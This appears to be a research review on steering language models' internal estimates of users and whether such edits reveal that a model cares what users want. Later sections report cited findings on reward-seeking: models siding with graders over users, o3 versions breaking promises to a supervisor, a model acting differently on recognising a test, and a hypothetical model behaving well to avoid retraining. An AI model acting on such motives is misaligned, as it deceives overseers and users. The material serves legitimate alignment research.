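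An edit could help to separate these explanations. Suppose Google steered Gemini's activations towards a higher social class. If the salary advice then jumped as it did in the small models, Gemini would still have a connection between class and salary, but the talk of Aspen would not have activated it strongly enough. If the advice stayed near $145,000 while book recommendations changed, that would support the explanation that Gemini uses its estimate of class only for some answers. Researchers outside Google could try the same test on the GLM and DeepSeek models in Transluce's comparison that have public weights.

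Tonneau and colleagues tested indirectly whether GPT-5.2 estimates the user's race. They asked it to infer race from the same prompts they had used for advice, with "unknown" as an option. It recognised Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. By default it answered "unknown". So when an implicit cue has no effect on GPT-5.2's advice, the most likely reason is often that the model hasn't made the inference.

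When GPT-5.2 did infer the user's race, its salary advice followed that inference more closely than the cue in the prompt. The recommended salary differed by about $1,239 between users it inferred to be Black and users it inferred to be White, compared with $238 between users whom the prompt signalled to be Black or White. The model's estimate of race therefore has some effect on its salary advice, although the difference would be only about 1.2% of a $100,000 salary. The inference made almost no difference to its answers to medical and legal questions.

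The answer can also change when the model draws no inference about the user. OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than that of the other two models. The researchers caution that a model's guess about race may depend on surface features or on how the question is framed, so it isn't direct evidence of what the model represents internally.

### Does later training control when an estimate counts?

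Early evidence for the proposal comes from OpenAI. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's models with the same requests under different user names and counted differences in their answers that reinforced harmful stereotypes. Across four models, this bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

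One of their examples suggests a less interesting reason for the drop. Before reinforcement learning, when asked "What is 44:4", GPT-4o-mini gave a user named "Melissa" an answer about adults and infants, and one named "Anthony" an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The model may have learned to suppress a gender stereotype, or it may have learned what the question meant, so that the stereotype no longer affected the answer.

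*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) looks for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B, in the related case of political leaning. Tam used 84 unfinished sentences to compare the model before and after its later training, taking readings along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The base model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the voice of that conservative think tank, while the trained model described the organisation from outside. The readings spanned a range of 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the trained one.

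Tam concludes that training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the output. But earlier work found that steering the trained model along this direction still makes its text more partisan, so some connection must remain. The narrower range suggests instead that ordinary prompts no longer push the activations far enough to affect the text. Tam also learned the direction from the trained model, so readings along it in the base model may not measure partisanship well. Finally, the experiment concerns the slant of the text, not an estimate of the user's politics.

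A different explanation is that later training changes what the model represents. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, asked Llama 3 70B to pair the words "black" and "white" with good and bad things, such as a wallet and a revolver. The trained model linked "black" with the bad things 91.4% of the time, against 64.1% for the base model, although it rejected the same stereotypes when asked about them openly. The smaller trained model, 8B, tended to represent the two words internally as colours rather than races.

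When Sun and colleagues copied in activations from a prompt that was clearly about race, the biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. So representing race can sometimes reduce bias, perhaps because it triggers what the model learned about avoiding stereotypes. If something similar happens with users, a model might give equal advice because it has recognised the user's race or class, rather than because it ignores its estimate. However, the experiment tested word associations and did not involve users asking for advice.

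In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared over 780 saved versions of models from different points in training, measuring how often each one assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. In one model, most of the bias appeared in roughly the first 7% of initial training, and the later stages changed it only slightly. This fits the proposal's claim that the associations survive later training. It is weak evidence about whether they affect advice, because the sentences describe other people, and a chatbot can assign a stereotyped sentence a high probability without the stereotype affecting its answers to users.

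The comparison between small and commercial models is also a poor test of the proposal. Small open models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct have also had later training, and they differ from Gemini in size, data and other ways. A better test would make the same edit to one model at each stage of its training. Fuentes and Mueller's comparison with base models comes closest to this, and there later training introduced the income gap in reading level. If later training controls how a model uses its estimate of the user, it can increase that use as well as restrict it.

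### Harm, preference and room to vary

Questions where harm is at stake also have a narrower range of sensible answers than questions of preference. Few answers make sense for a question about pay or chest pain, while thousands of novels would suit most readers, so any small influence, including an emoji, can more easily change a book recommendation. In OpenAI's study, open-ended tasks such as writing a story likewise produced the most harmful stereotypes, which a rule against harm should have prevented. Similarly, in pilot tests by Zhong and colleagues, the tasks that showed no effect of identity tended to have fairly objective answers that the model already got right.

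Their main results don't fit neatly into either category. A lower grade for the same answer isn't a user preference, so it would be odd to call it personalisation. But grading and self-assessment leave room for judgment, which favours the simpler explanation.

Researchers could test the two explanations with questions on which their predictions differ. One question could ask for a cover letter, which can vary in many ways, though giving women weaker letters would be discrimination. Another could ask the model to choose between two films, which is a matter of taste but allows only two answers. If later training has taught models to separate harm from preference, editing the estimate of the user's gender should change the choice of film but not the strength of the letter. If all that matters is how much the answer can vary, the letter should change more than the choice of film.

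## Whether an edit changes the estimate or pushes the answer directly

The tests with cover letters and films assume that researchers can edit a model's estimate of the user's gender. A vector for "female user" may do that, or it may just make words about dresses and romance more likely, whatever the model's estimate is. Either effect could change the choice of film.

### Two paths to the answer

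Viégas and Wattenberg drew these alternatives in their 2024 talk, under the heading "A world model or a word model?" A conversation can affect the answer through an estimate of the user, or directly, through what their slides call "simple word associations":

```
                 +--> estimate of the user --+
conversation ----+                           +--> answer
                 +------ direct path --------+
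```

They counted the Rolls-Royce comparison as evidence that the conversation affects the estimate, and the edited flight advice as evidence that the estimate affects the answer. With the user's class set to "middle", the chatbot named airlines with direct flights from Boston to Hawaii, but when steered towards "low", it said there were none. The vector may have made talk of connecting flights more likely without changing the estimate. But the talk also mentions research by Anthropic in which models were "lazy" with users who seemed less educated, so a lower estimate of the user could also have led to a worse answer.

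An invented example shows how to separate the paths. Suppose a user asks for a hotel, and the price the model suggests depends on two internal numbers between 0 and 1. R is its estimate of how likely the user is to be rich, and L is how strongly the activations represent luxury as a topic:

price = 100 + 80R + 40L

Without any cue, R is 0.2 and L is 0, so the model suggests $116 a night. When the user mentions owning a Rolls-Royce, R rises to 0.7 and L to 1, and the price rises to $196. The total effect of the cue is $80.

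A researcher would set R to 0.7 and leave L at 0 to find the part of the effect that goes through the estimate. The price is then $156, so this path accounts for $40. Setting L to 1 and leaving R at 0.2 also gives $156, so the direct path accounts for the other $40.

The effects of the estimate and the direct path don't always sum to the total effect. If talk of luxury affected the answer more when the model took the user to be rich, the formula might include an extra 20 × R × L. The total effect would then be $94, with $40 from the estimate alone, $44 from the direct path alone, and $10 from their interaction.

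An edit can also act on R, L or both. Suppose the researcher tries two vectors and also asks whether the user could get legal aid (free or cheap help from a lawyer for people with low incomes). The probability that the model says yes is 0.6 − 0.5R.

| | R | L | Hotel price | Probability of "yes" to legal aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.2 | 0 | $116 | 50% |
| Vector that mostly changes the estimate | 0.7 | 0 | $156 | 25% |
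| Vector that mostly changes the topic | 0.3 | 0.8 | $156 | 45% |

The researcher can tell the two vectors apart with the question about legal aid, because its answer depends on the user's income and not on luxury as a topic. Hotel prices won't show the difference, however many hotels the researcher asks about.

The size of the edit also matters. An edit measures how much of the Rolls-Royce's effect goes through the estimate only if it moves R as far as the Rolls-Royce does. Chen and colleagues didn't match their edits to their cues in this way, and many of the other edits are much larger than any shift a user's words would cause.

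Holmov and colleagues hold that a model's behaviour can settle whether an estimate changed, without a look inside the model. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which beliefs are whatever explains and predicts behaviour. On this view, an edit has changed the estimate if the model's answers change together, as they would if it took the user to be someone else. The two vectors in the table would still count as different, since they lead to different answers about legal aid.

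### Which study passed which test

A question like the one about legal aid is the most direct test, if the researchers predict the direction of the change beforehand and the answer doesn't use words associated with the attribute. Each of the other tests rules out a narrower explanation.

A vector that represents only luxury as a topic would easily beat a random control. Kwon tried a somewhat stricter control, steering with vectors made by the same procedure as the real vector but from probes trained on shuffled labels. These changed at most 10 and 9 replies on the two smaller Qwen models, compared with 14 and 16 for the real vector, although in an earlier run one shuffled-label vector tied with the real one.

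Editing an irrelevant attribute is an even stricter control, because the control vector also represents something about the user. But it can't rule out that the effect comes from attributes close to the intended one.

Leakage is harder to interpret, because a real change in one estimate should also change some others. If a model's estimate of the user's age drops to that of a child, its estimate of the user's education should drop too. Researchers could compare the leakage with how the model's estimates correlate in unedited conversations. If a model rates 60% of angry users as hostile, an edit towards anger should make it rate about 60% of users as hostile, but should hardly change its estimates of which continent they are from. Holmov and colleagues have the data for this comparison, since they collected thirteen estimates for each text.

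A word-count baseline can only help show what the vector represents, not whether the edit works. Researchers can also check whether an edit changes the answer in the same way as a real cue or a plain statement about the user.

| | Question on another subject | Random control | Irrelevant attribute | Leakage | Word counts | Agreement with a cue or statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard dashboard | Passed in a later test: giving up correct sums | Passed in the same later test | Not reported | Not reported | Failed: about equal | Passed for stated attributes |
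| Yan and colleagues | Not tested: recommendations only | Passed for Qwen's race edit | Failed once: a gender edit mainly cut age-related films | Passed in 3 of 7 successful settings | Not tested | Partly: directions from stated identities had weaker effects |
| Choi and colleagues | Not tested: infoboxes only | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested |
| Holmov and colleagues | Passed on Llama: fewer refusals | Passed: 78% against 13% on Llama | Passed: gender did no more than a random edit | Failed: 37% of other answers flipped | Not tested | Not tested |
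| Kwon | Not tested: feedback only | Passed by one reply, for recognition only | Not tested | Failed: requested criticism also fell | Passed: 1.00 against 0.48 | Passed: matched an instruction |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Unclear: hiring decisions changed | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Failed: unedited hiring didn't follow the direction |

No study passed every test, and nearly half of the table's cells are effectively blank. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* reports no random control and no measure of leakage for its edits, so the best evidence about them comes from a blog post published two years later. Holmov and colleagues have the best set of controls for a single result, the drop in refusals, but their intent vector is almost parallel to three other vectors.

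Steering towards expertise made Gemma-2-2B hire more candidates, even though the candidates were not the user. If the vector represented only "this user is an expert", the model would have little reason to hire more of the people whose CVs the user passes on. The vector more likely represents competence in general, whether the user's or someone else's. A good test question should therefore depend on the user in particular, and researchers should also check that the edit doesn't change the model's estimates of other people.

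### Changing the wording when nobody can set the estimate

The middle step in a causal chain is called a *mediator*, and here the mediator is the user estimate. Jin and colleagues, who saw no way to set it directly, defined its effect on the answer as follows. Write do(B = b) for forcing the inferred background B to take the value b, whatever the text suggests. The background has an effect if there are two values, b₀ and b₁, for which the model's possible answers have different probabilities:

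P(answer | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(answer | do(B = b₁))

Their substitute for forcing B is what they call *indirect intervention*:

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as American and British.
2. Take a question written in the style of the first.
3. Rewrite it in the style of the second, keeping the meaning the same.
4. Collect the model's answers to both versions.
5. Repeat this for many questions, and test whether the paired answers differ.

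If the outcome is a number, the last step uses a permutation test. Suppose in four pairs, the essay written for one kind of user scores 2, 1, 3 and 2 points higher, an average of 2. If the background made no difference, each gap was as likely to go the other way. Of the 16 ways to assign plus and minus signs to the four gaps, only two (all plus or all minus) give an average at least as far from zero as 2. The p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, so four pairs are too few to show an effect at the usual threshold of 0.05.

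For free text, the researchers give each pair of answers a similarity score from 0 to 1 and count how many pairs fall below a threshold chosen in advance. If 9 out of 10 pairs do, the p-value is about 0.01. The threshold must be chosen carefully, because two answers to an identical question can also differ. When there are more than two backgrounds, the researchers divide the significance level of 0.05 by the number of comparisons.

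The method assumes that the text affects the answer only through its meaning and through the background the model infers for the user. Jin and colleagues' causal diagram therefore has no arrow directly from the wording to the answer. But "colour" may occur near descriptions of black and white footballs in British text, so the spelling could change the answer without the model inferring anything about the user.

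Researchers with access to the activations can now close this gap by combining the two methods. They could ask the question in both spellings and edit the activations so that the model's nationality reading is the same each time. If the answers still differ, some of the spelling's effect doesn't go through that reading. If the difference disappears, and a random edit of the same size doesn't remove it, the effect probably goes through whatever the edited direction represents. The blog post on emoji describes a similar test, which kept the emoji and steered the gender reading back, but only in one conversation.

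### A variable that can be read but doesn't control the answer

An edit can also fail to change the answer at all. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a variable that describes a gambler's situation rather than the user. People who have lost money tend to take more risk while they could still win it back and less once the loss is settled, which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett described such situations to language models and asked them for a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

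In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, they averaged the activations at layer 18 for 756 matched pairs of prompts and took the difference between "settled" and "still open". This direction distinguished the two situations in new prompts as well, including some written by another company's model. They then steered along it on 648 prompts about casinos and investments, adding the vector at the last token position:

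| Strength | Average change in bet (francs) | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.24 | 0 |
| +75 | +8.21 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.24 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.80 | 0 |

The average bet rose slightly whether the edit used the direction or its reverse, and the typical bet didn't change. If the direction controlled how much the model bets, reversing it should have reversed the change.

The researchers also show how a correlation can mislead. Across all prompts, bets were 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in the reading. After they controlled for the prompt's subject, the amount of money and similar features, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the change in the reading hardly predicted the change in the bet (r = 0.07). Yan and colleagues found their correlations in matched conversations, which avoids much of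 this problem, but establishing a cause would still require an edit.

As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify each situation as settled or open. It chose "settled" 14.0% of the time without an edit, 19.8% when steered towards "settled" and 12.0% when steered towards "open". So an edit can change what a model calls a situation without changing how it acts on it, though the shift here was small and the model's accuracy stayed close to chance. The same could happen with belief self-distillation, where most of the evidence comes from the model's answers to questions about the user.

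The null result doesn't prove that Gemma ignores whether a loss is settled. The model's bets had not followed the human pattern in the first place, so there may have been no effect to control. Walsh and Barkett also tried only one direction at one layer. Kwon first tried the difference between averages at the layer where the probe detected the sender's intention most accurately, but strengthening it tended to increase unrequested feedback. Kwon later found a vector and layer that worked.

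### The same answer by a different route

Chen and colleagues found that an edit can have the same effects as stating the attribute in the prompt, but the two may produce them in different ways.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does to the activations. They had a model write an answer under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic. Then they ran the model on the same answer twice, with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations at each token *i*:

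Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv at every token it edits, so it would reproduce the effect of the prompt only if all the Δᵢ had the same direction and length. But their lengths varied in Llama-3.2-3B, where the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Heyman and Vandeputte saw similar patterns with other instructions and models.

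They therefore let the strength of the edit depend on the activation:

h' = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

If w·h + b is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, the edit adds 3αv at the first and nothing at the second. The researchers fitted *w*, *b* and *v* so that the edited model imitates the prompted one. This worked better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially among coherent answers, and compared well with prompting on two of them.

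They also trained some versions only to make the prompted answer likely, without requiring the activations to match. These less faithful edits sometimes worked better for attributes that a single direction captures poorly. An edit that strongly controls the answer therefore may not resemble what the model normally does.

These experiments used instructions about how to reply, and a cue about the user might act differently. An effect that varies from word to word would also be compatible with a user estimate. A model might use its estimate of the user's income only when it is about to name a price, whereas a constant edit also pushes every other word. Researchers could test how a cue acts by subtracting the activations for a cued and a neutral conversation at every token of the same answer, and checking at which tokens the difference lies along the steering vector. Yan and colleagues made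 this kind of comparison, but only at the last token before the answer.

### Vectors built to carry a user's preferences

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model's estimate changes. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted chatbots to suit people's tastes. They give the example of a low-income woman who writes "I want to treat myself!" and gets a list of Michelin-starred restaurants she can't afford.

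To build a vector for cost, they had GPT-4o write answers for people who want luxury and for people who want to save money. They trained probes to distinguish the model's activations on the two sets, and steered with the probes' weights. Other vectors covered touristy or "hipster" places, child-friendly or adult ones, mornings or evenings, and Asian or American food. The training examples for all these vectors were the chatbot's answers, whereas the Harvard team used conversations with different kinds of user.

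The preference itself is a number stored outside the language model. In one version of the chatbot, the user sets it with a slider. In another, a separate classifier estimates how dissatisfied the user's latest message is, and the system adjusts the number:

new strength = old strength + p(dissatisfaction × direction)

The direction is positive if the user seems to want more luxury and negative if they want lower prices, and *p* rescales the result. In a study with 14 people, the steered chatbots matched participants' preferences better than one that relied on prompts alone. The model would suggest cheaper restaurants to the woman in the example even if it still took her to be rich.

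The vector for child-friendly places shows why this differs from editing an estimate. A parent looking for a family restaurant wants one that welcomes children, but should still get an answer written for an adult. A vector that made the model take the user for a child should also simplify the model's language and change its advice about money or alcohol. Researchers could compare the two vectors on such questions to see whether the Harvard team's "child" vector does more than introduce child-friendly content.

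*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers a person's values before steering. One network compresses the person's survey answers into 32 numbers, and another turns these into a unit vector for layer 10 of Llama-3-8B. The researchers train the second network to make Llama choose the same options as the person, such as "religion is important in my life". Llama is then answering in the person's place, so it needs no estimate of anyone it is talking to. The vectors still carry information about the person's values, which comes from outside Llama. Their leading direction corresponds to a recognisable scale of values, and the positions it gave new respondents to the World Values Survey had a correlation of 0.73 with their actual positions.

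One of their controls, steering with a vector computed from somebody else's answers, would be useful in studies of user estimates. It measures how much of the benefit is specific to one person. The other person's vector comes from the same network, has the same length and is just as well suited to changing Llama's choices, so it is a stricter comparison than a random vector. By this measure, steering gained about twice as much as putting the person's answers in the prompt on one opinion dataset, about five times as much on a synthetic food dataset, and about the same on the World Values Survey.

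### Models that notice the edit

An edit could also change an answer because the model detects that something is wrong. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice changes to their activations. The experimenters told the model that they might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then added a vector for a concept and asked whether it noticed anything. One vector was the difference between the activations for a text in capital letters and those for a control text. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

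Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both old models by now, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one.

If a researcher injects a vector for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the vector has made that word likely. To say that it notices an unusual thought, the model has to do something more with the injected content. Asking for the user's gender after injecting "female" is like the first question, because the model may answer "female" only because the vector has made that word likely.

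In another of the study's experiments, models could copy out a sentence correctly while reporting a concept injected at the same tokens, so they kept the injected content separate from the text. If a model did this with a "female user" vector, it might treat "female" as a stray thought of its own and not as a fact about the user.

In another experiment, the researchers prefilled Claude's reply with the word "bread" where it was unnatural. Claude normally called the word an accident. When they also injected a vector for bread into the activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude used the injected content as evidence for a further judgment, and it would have to use an edited estimate of the user in the same way.

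None of the six studies of user estimates reports asking the edited model whether it noticed anything. Most of their models are much smaller than Opus 4, and nobody had warned the models about injections, so they may rarely have noticed the edits. But some of the edits were very large, and a model can react to an odd activation without mentioning it. Researchers could ask the model at each edit strength whether it noticed anything, and check whether the change in its answers depends on noticing the edit.

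## What editing a user estimate can show about whether a model cares what users want

Even if an edit really changes a model's estimate of what a user wants, and the answer changes to match, this does not by itself show that the model cares what users want. Here, "caring" means that the user getting what they want is one of the model's goals in itself, not just a means to something else, such as a good rating. Caring in this sense does not require the model to feel anything.

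### Telling the model and editing it

Suppose a user shares a poem, and a researcher wants to know whether the model adapts to a wish for honest criticism. The easiest test is to add "This user wants honest criticism" to the prompt, but that sentence works much like an instruction. A model that had no interest in the user and simply followed instructions would also criticise the poem. Editing the model's internal estimate of what the user wants adds no text to obey, so if the model then criticises the poem, that estimate has probably affected its answer. Editing can therefore show more than prompting, though its effect may be no stronger. In Kwon's experiment on recognition and critique, an instruction worked about as well as the edit.

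*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons not to state a preference in the prompt. The model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants to see. In one example, GPT-5.5 read that users and an automated grader preferred different styles of code, treated this as a test, and chose the users' style. From its answer alone, the model would have seemed to put users first.

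Still, an edit may act partly as an instruction. People usually ask for what they want, so a model may represent "this user wants comfort" in much the same way as "this user has asked for comfort". Cheng and colleagues added sentences such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" to prompts. Almost all of the probes they steered with gave higher readings for these prompts than for prompts with the opposite instruction, so their edits may partly imitate an instruction.

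### A flatterer, a salesman and a friend

If a salesman, a friend and a flatterer learn that a customer wants a quiet car rather than a fast one, the salesman changes his pitch, the friend changes her advice, and the flatterer praises the customer's taste for quiet cars. Editing their beliefs about the customer would likewise change how all three behave, which would show that they use those beliefs but not why they use them.

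The same estimate can also lead to different behaviour. In *Social Priors*, the variant trained on descriptions of antisocial users was more likely to assume that people asking for advice wanted validation, yet its replies were the least sycophantic. It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Despite this suspicion, it gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did. The training also raised the model's own scores for traits such as manipulativeness, so it changed more than the user estimate. Still, the results illustrate that a model's behaviour depends on both the estimate and what the model is inclined to do with it.

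A definition in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) helps distinguish the salesman from the friend. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. The salesman could go home and lose nothing if his commission were guaranteed. If the customer were instead certain to get a suitable car, the friend could go home, but the salesman would keep selling as long as his commission depended on it. Changing only their beliefs about what the customer wants is not enough to reveal their motives.

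Psychologists have used a similar approach with people. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) argues that empathy can produce a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit someone else. In one experiment, described in the encyclopedia article *Empathy altruism*, participants could help a student called Carol. Some expected to see her in class in a wheelchair, while others expected never to see her again. People with low empathy helped much less often if they could avoid seeing her, but people with high empathy helped about equally often in both cases. This suggests that people with high empathy weren't helping only to escape an uncomfortable sight. They could still have had another selfish motive, such as avoiding punishment, which In-Mind's *Altruism* lists as a possibility. Critics have argued that selfish explanations can fit the results equally well.

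### Three edits and four explanations

The equivalent for a language model would be to edit three estimates separately: what the user wants, what the user would approve of, and whether the user could notice a bad answer. The following example is reasoning, not a finding.

A user sends a model the terms of a pension plan and writes, "Can you go over this before I join?" A clause near the end allows the yearly fee to double after five years. A researcher measures how often the model warns the user about this clause. Without an edit, the model estimates that the user wants to know about drawbacks, would be pleased to hear about them, and would eventually notice if the model missed one.

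| Why the model warns her | Edit: she only wants to know the deadline | Edit: she would be more pleased by reassurance | Edit: she would never notice the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares what she wants | Fewer warnings | As many warnings, perhaps in a gentler tone | No change |
| It seeks her approval | Fewer warnings, if she would like a shorter answer | Fewer warnings | Fewer warnings, if finding the clause takes effort |
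| It obeys the instructions it perceives | Fewer warnings, if it treats the want as a request | No change | No change |
| It follows a habit from training | No change, unless the estimate triggers another habit | No change, with the same exception | No change, with the same exception |

Suppose the unedited model mentions the fee in 90 of 100 summaries, and editing its estimate of what the user wants lowers this to 40. Editing its estimate of whether she would approve gives 88, editing its estimate of whether she would notice gives 89, and random edits give between 87 and 92. These results would count against approval-seeking, but they would fit either caring or obedience. A test to separate those two could have the user write "Just tell me the deadline" while an edit makes the model estimate that she really wants to avoid a bad plan. An obedient model would give only the deadline, while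 a caring one would probably add the warning.

Habits are harder to rule out. Training could have taught the model to warn cautious people about fees and to be brief with busy ones, without giving it any goal. The researcher could test for this with a want too unusual for training to have produced a habit. For example, the user might teach a class on pensions and want to show her students the worst plan on the market. A model that pursues what she wants should then treat the rising fee as an advantage.

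The edits also have to be precise. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome it doesn't believe it can influence. So an edit to the model's estimate of whether the user would notice must not change its estimates that the fee would cost her money and that a warning could prevent this. Otherwise, even a caring model would have no reason to mention the fee.

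### What researchers have tried

Kwon edited estimates of what users want, and so did Cheng's team. The research on approval is mostly about graders, the automated processes that score a model's answers during training. No published study seems to have edited an estimate of whether the user could notice a bad answer, or to have edited all three estimates in the same model.

Højmark and colleagues came closest to setting what users want against what earns approval. They changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles, memos and style guides. One copy of the model read that the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. Another copy read the reverse. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used that style:

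gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For one way of writing lists in Python, the gap was 29 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 83 points for a version of it that had learned to cheat on coding tests.

Earlier attempts changed only one party's preference, and the results were misleading. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, in the pension example, a model that estimates that reassurance would please the user might infer that she wants it. Fewer warnings could then result from caring about what she wants as easily as from seeking her approval. To distinguish the two, the researcher would need to edit both estimates at once, in opposite directions.

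Coding style matters little to most people, so the team also tested honesty, with OpenAI's leadership in place of users. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model trained for capabilities, without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
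|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% shows that the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, even though it looks like the more honest of the two versions in the last column.

In tests for its system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic edited Mythos 5's activations during coding tasks to steer it away from representing that a grader would judge its work. The model then hedged less over minor decisions, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and said less often that it was following the user's instructions. Its reward fell, but the content of its solutions changed little. Some of what looked like attention to the user may therefore have been meant for the grader. However, two of the three vectors used for steering came from prompts about exploiting a judge, one of which mentioned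 style, so the edits may have directly changed how the model presented its work.

Edits to beliefs about approval can also have much wider effects. The blog post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports steering Qwen3.6-27B with the difference between "a script will verify your answer" and "a human will evaluate your answer". Steering towards the script made the model less agreeable and more willing to kill someone in a simulated scenario, though it isn't clear why a belief about grading should do this. A commenter found that the vector combined who does the grading with what earns a good grade (a correct answer or overall quality), and that steering with either part alone had a large effect on the killing rate. If editing the model's estimate of a user's approval also changed its character in this way, fewer warnings about the pension fee would not show that the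 model had been seeking approval.

### When the answer stays the same

If the model keeps warning the user about the fee after an edit to its estimate of what she wants, it may not care what she wants. But the edit may also have failed to change the estimate the model acts on. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes could read sycophancy from the residual stream, but steering with the probes' directions failed. Steering worked only in a small number of attention heads.

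The model may also have the new estimate but not use it for this kind of question, perhaps because training discouraged doing so, as may have happened with the commercial models' salary advice. Like a good friend, a model that cares about the user's welfare might also sometimes go against what she wants, for example by mentioning the fee when she only wants the deadline.

A partial remedy is to try the same edit on a question where following the user's wishes is harmless and easy, such as how long the summary should be. If the length changes but the warnings don't, the edit has at least changed something the model uses. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their training method. If it shows no effect on a new model, they can't tell whether the model is indifferent to the grader or the method failed.

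### How much a pattern of edits could establish

In ordinary conversations, a helpful answer usually gives users what they want, earns their approval and follows their instructions, so good behaviour doesn't show which of these motivates the model. Editing the model's estimate of the user can separate these motives without staging a situation that the model might recognise as a test. There is also some support for explaining a model's behaviour by its beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a degree of belief from a model's outputs, used it to predict responses to new prompts, and found that this is a useful way to describe highly capable models. Saying that a model cares what users want could be justified in the same way, if it predicted the effects of new edits better than the other explanations did.

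Researchers can also check such a method on models whose motives they already know. Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please graders, one to please OpenAI's leadership and one to please users. Their method correctly identified the first two motives on all four sets of coding tasks. But the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users on three of the four sets. The researchers blame that model's training, not the method, but the failure occurred in the case closest to caring what users want.

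The objection to the test is that a model with a different motive could produce the whole pattern in the table's first row. For example, a model that wants to avoid retraining might warn the user about the fee even if she would prefer reassurance and would never notice the omission, because its developers might read the conversation. Ruling this out would require also editing the model's estimate of whether anyone could notice. Even then, the model might behave well out of habit or in case that estimate was wrong. Each added edit rules out a particular alternative to caring, as the experiment with Carol did, but there is no obvious limit to the number of possible alternatives.

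Some purposes may not require finishing the list. Someone choosing a pension mainly needs to know whether the model will still mention the fee when reassurance would please her more and she couldn't catch the omission. Researchers could find this out directly by editing the model's estimates, at least for the situations they test. A model's motive matters more in situations nobody has tested, where a model that cares about the user and one that fears retraining may behave differently.
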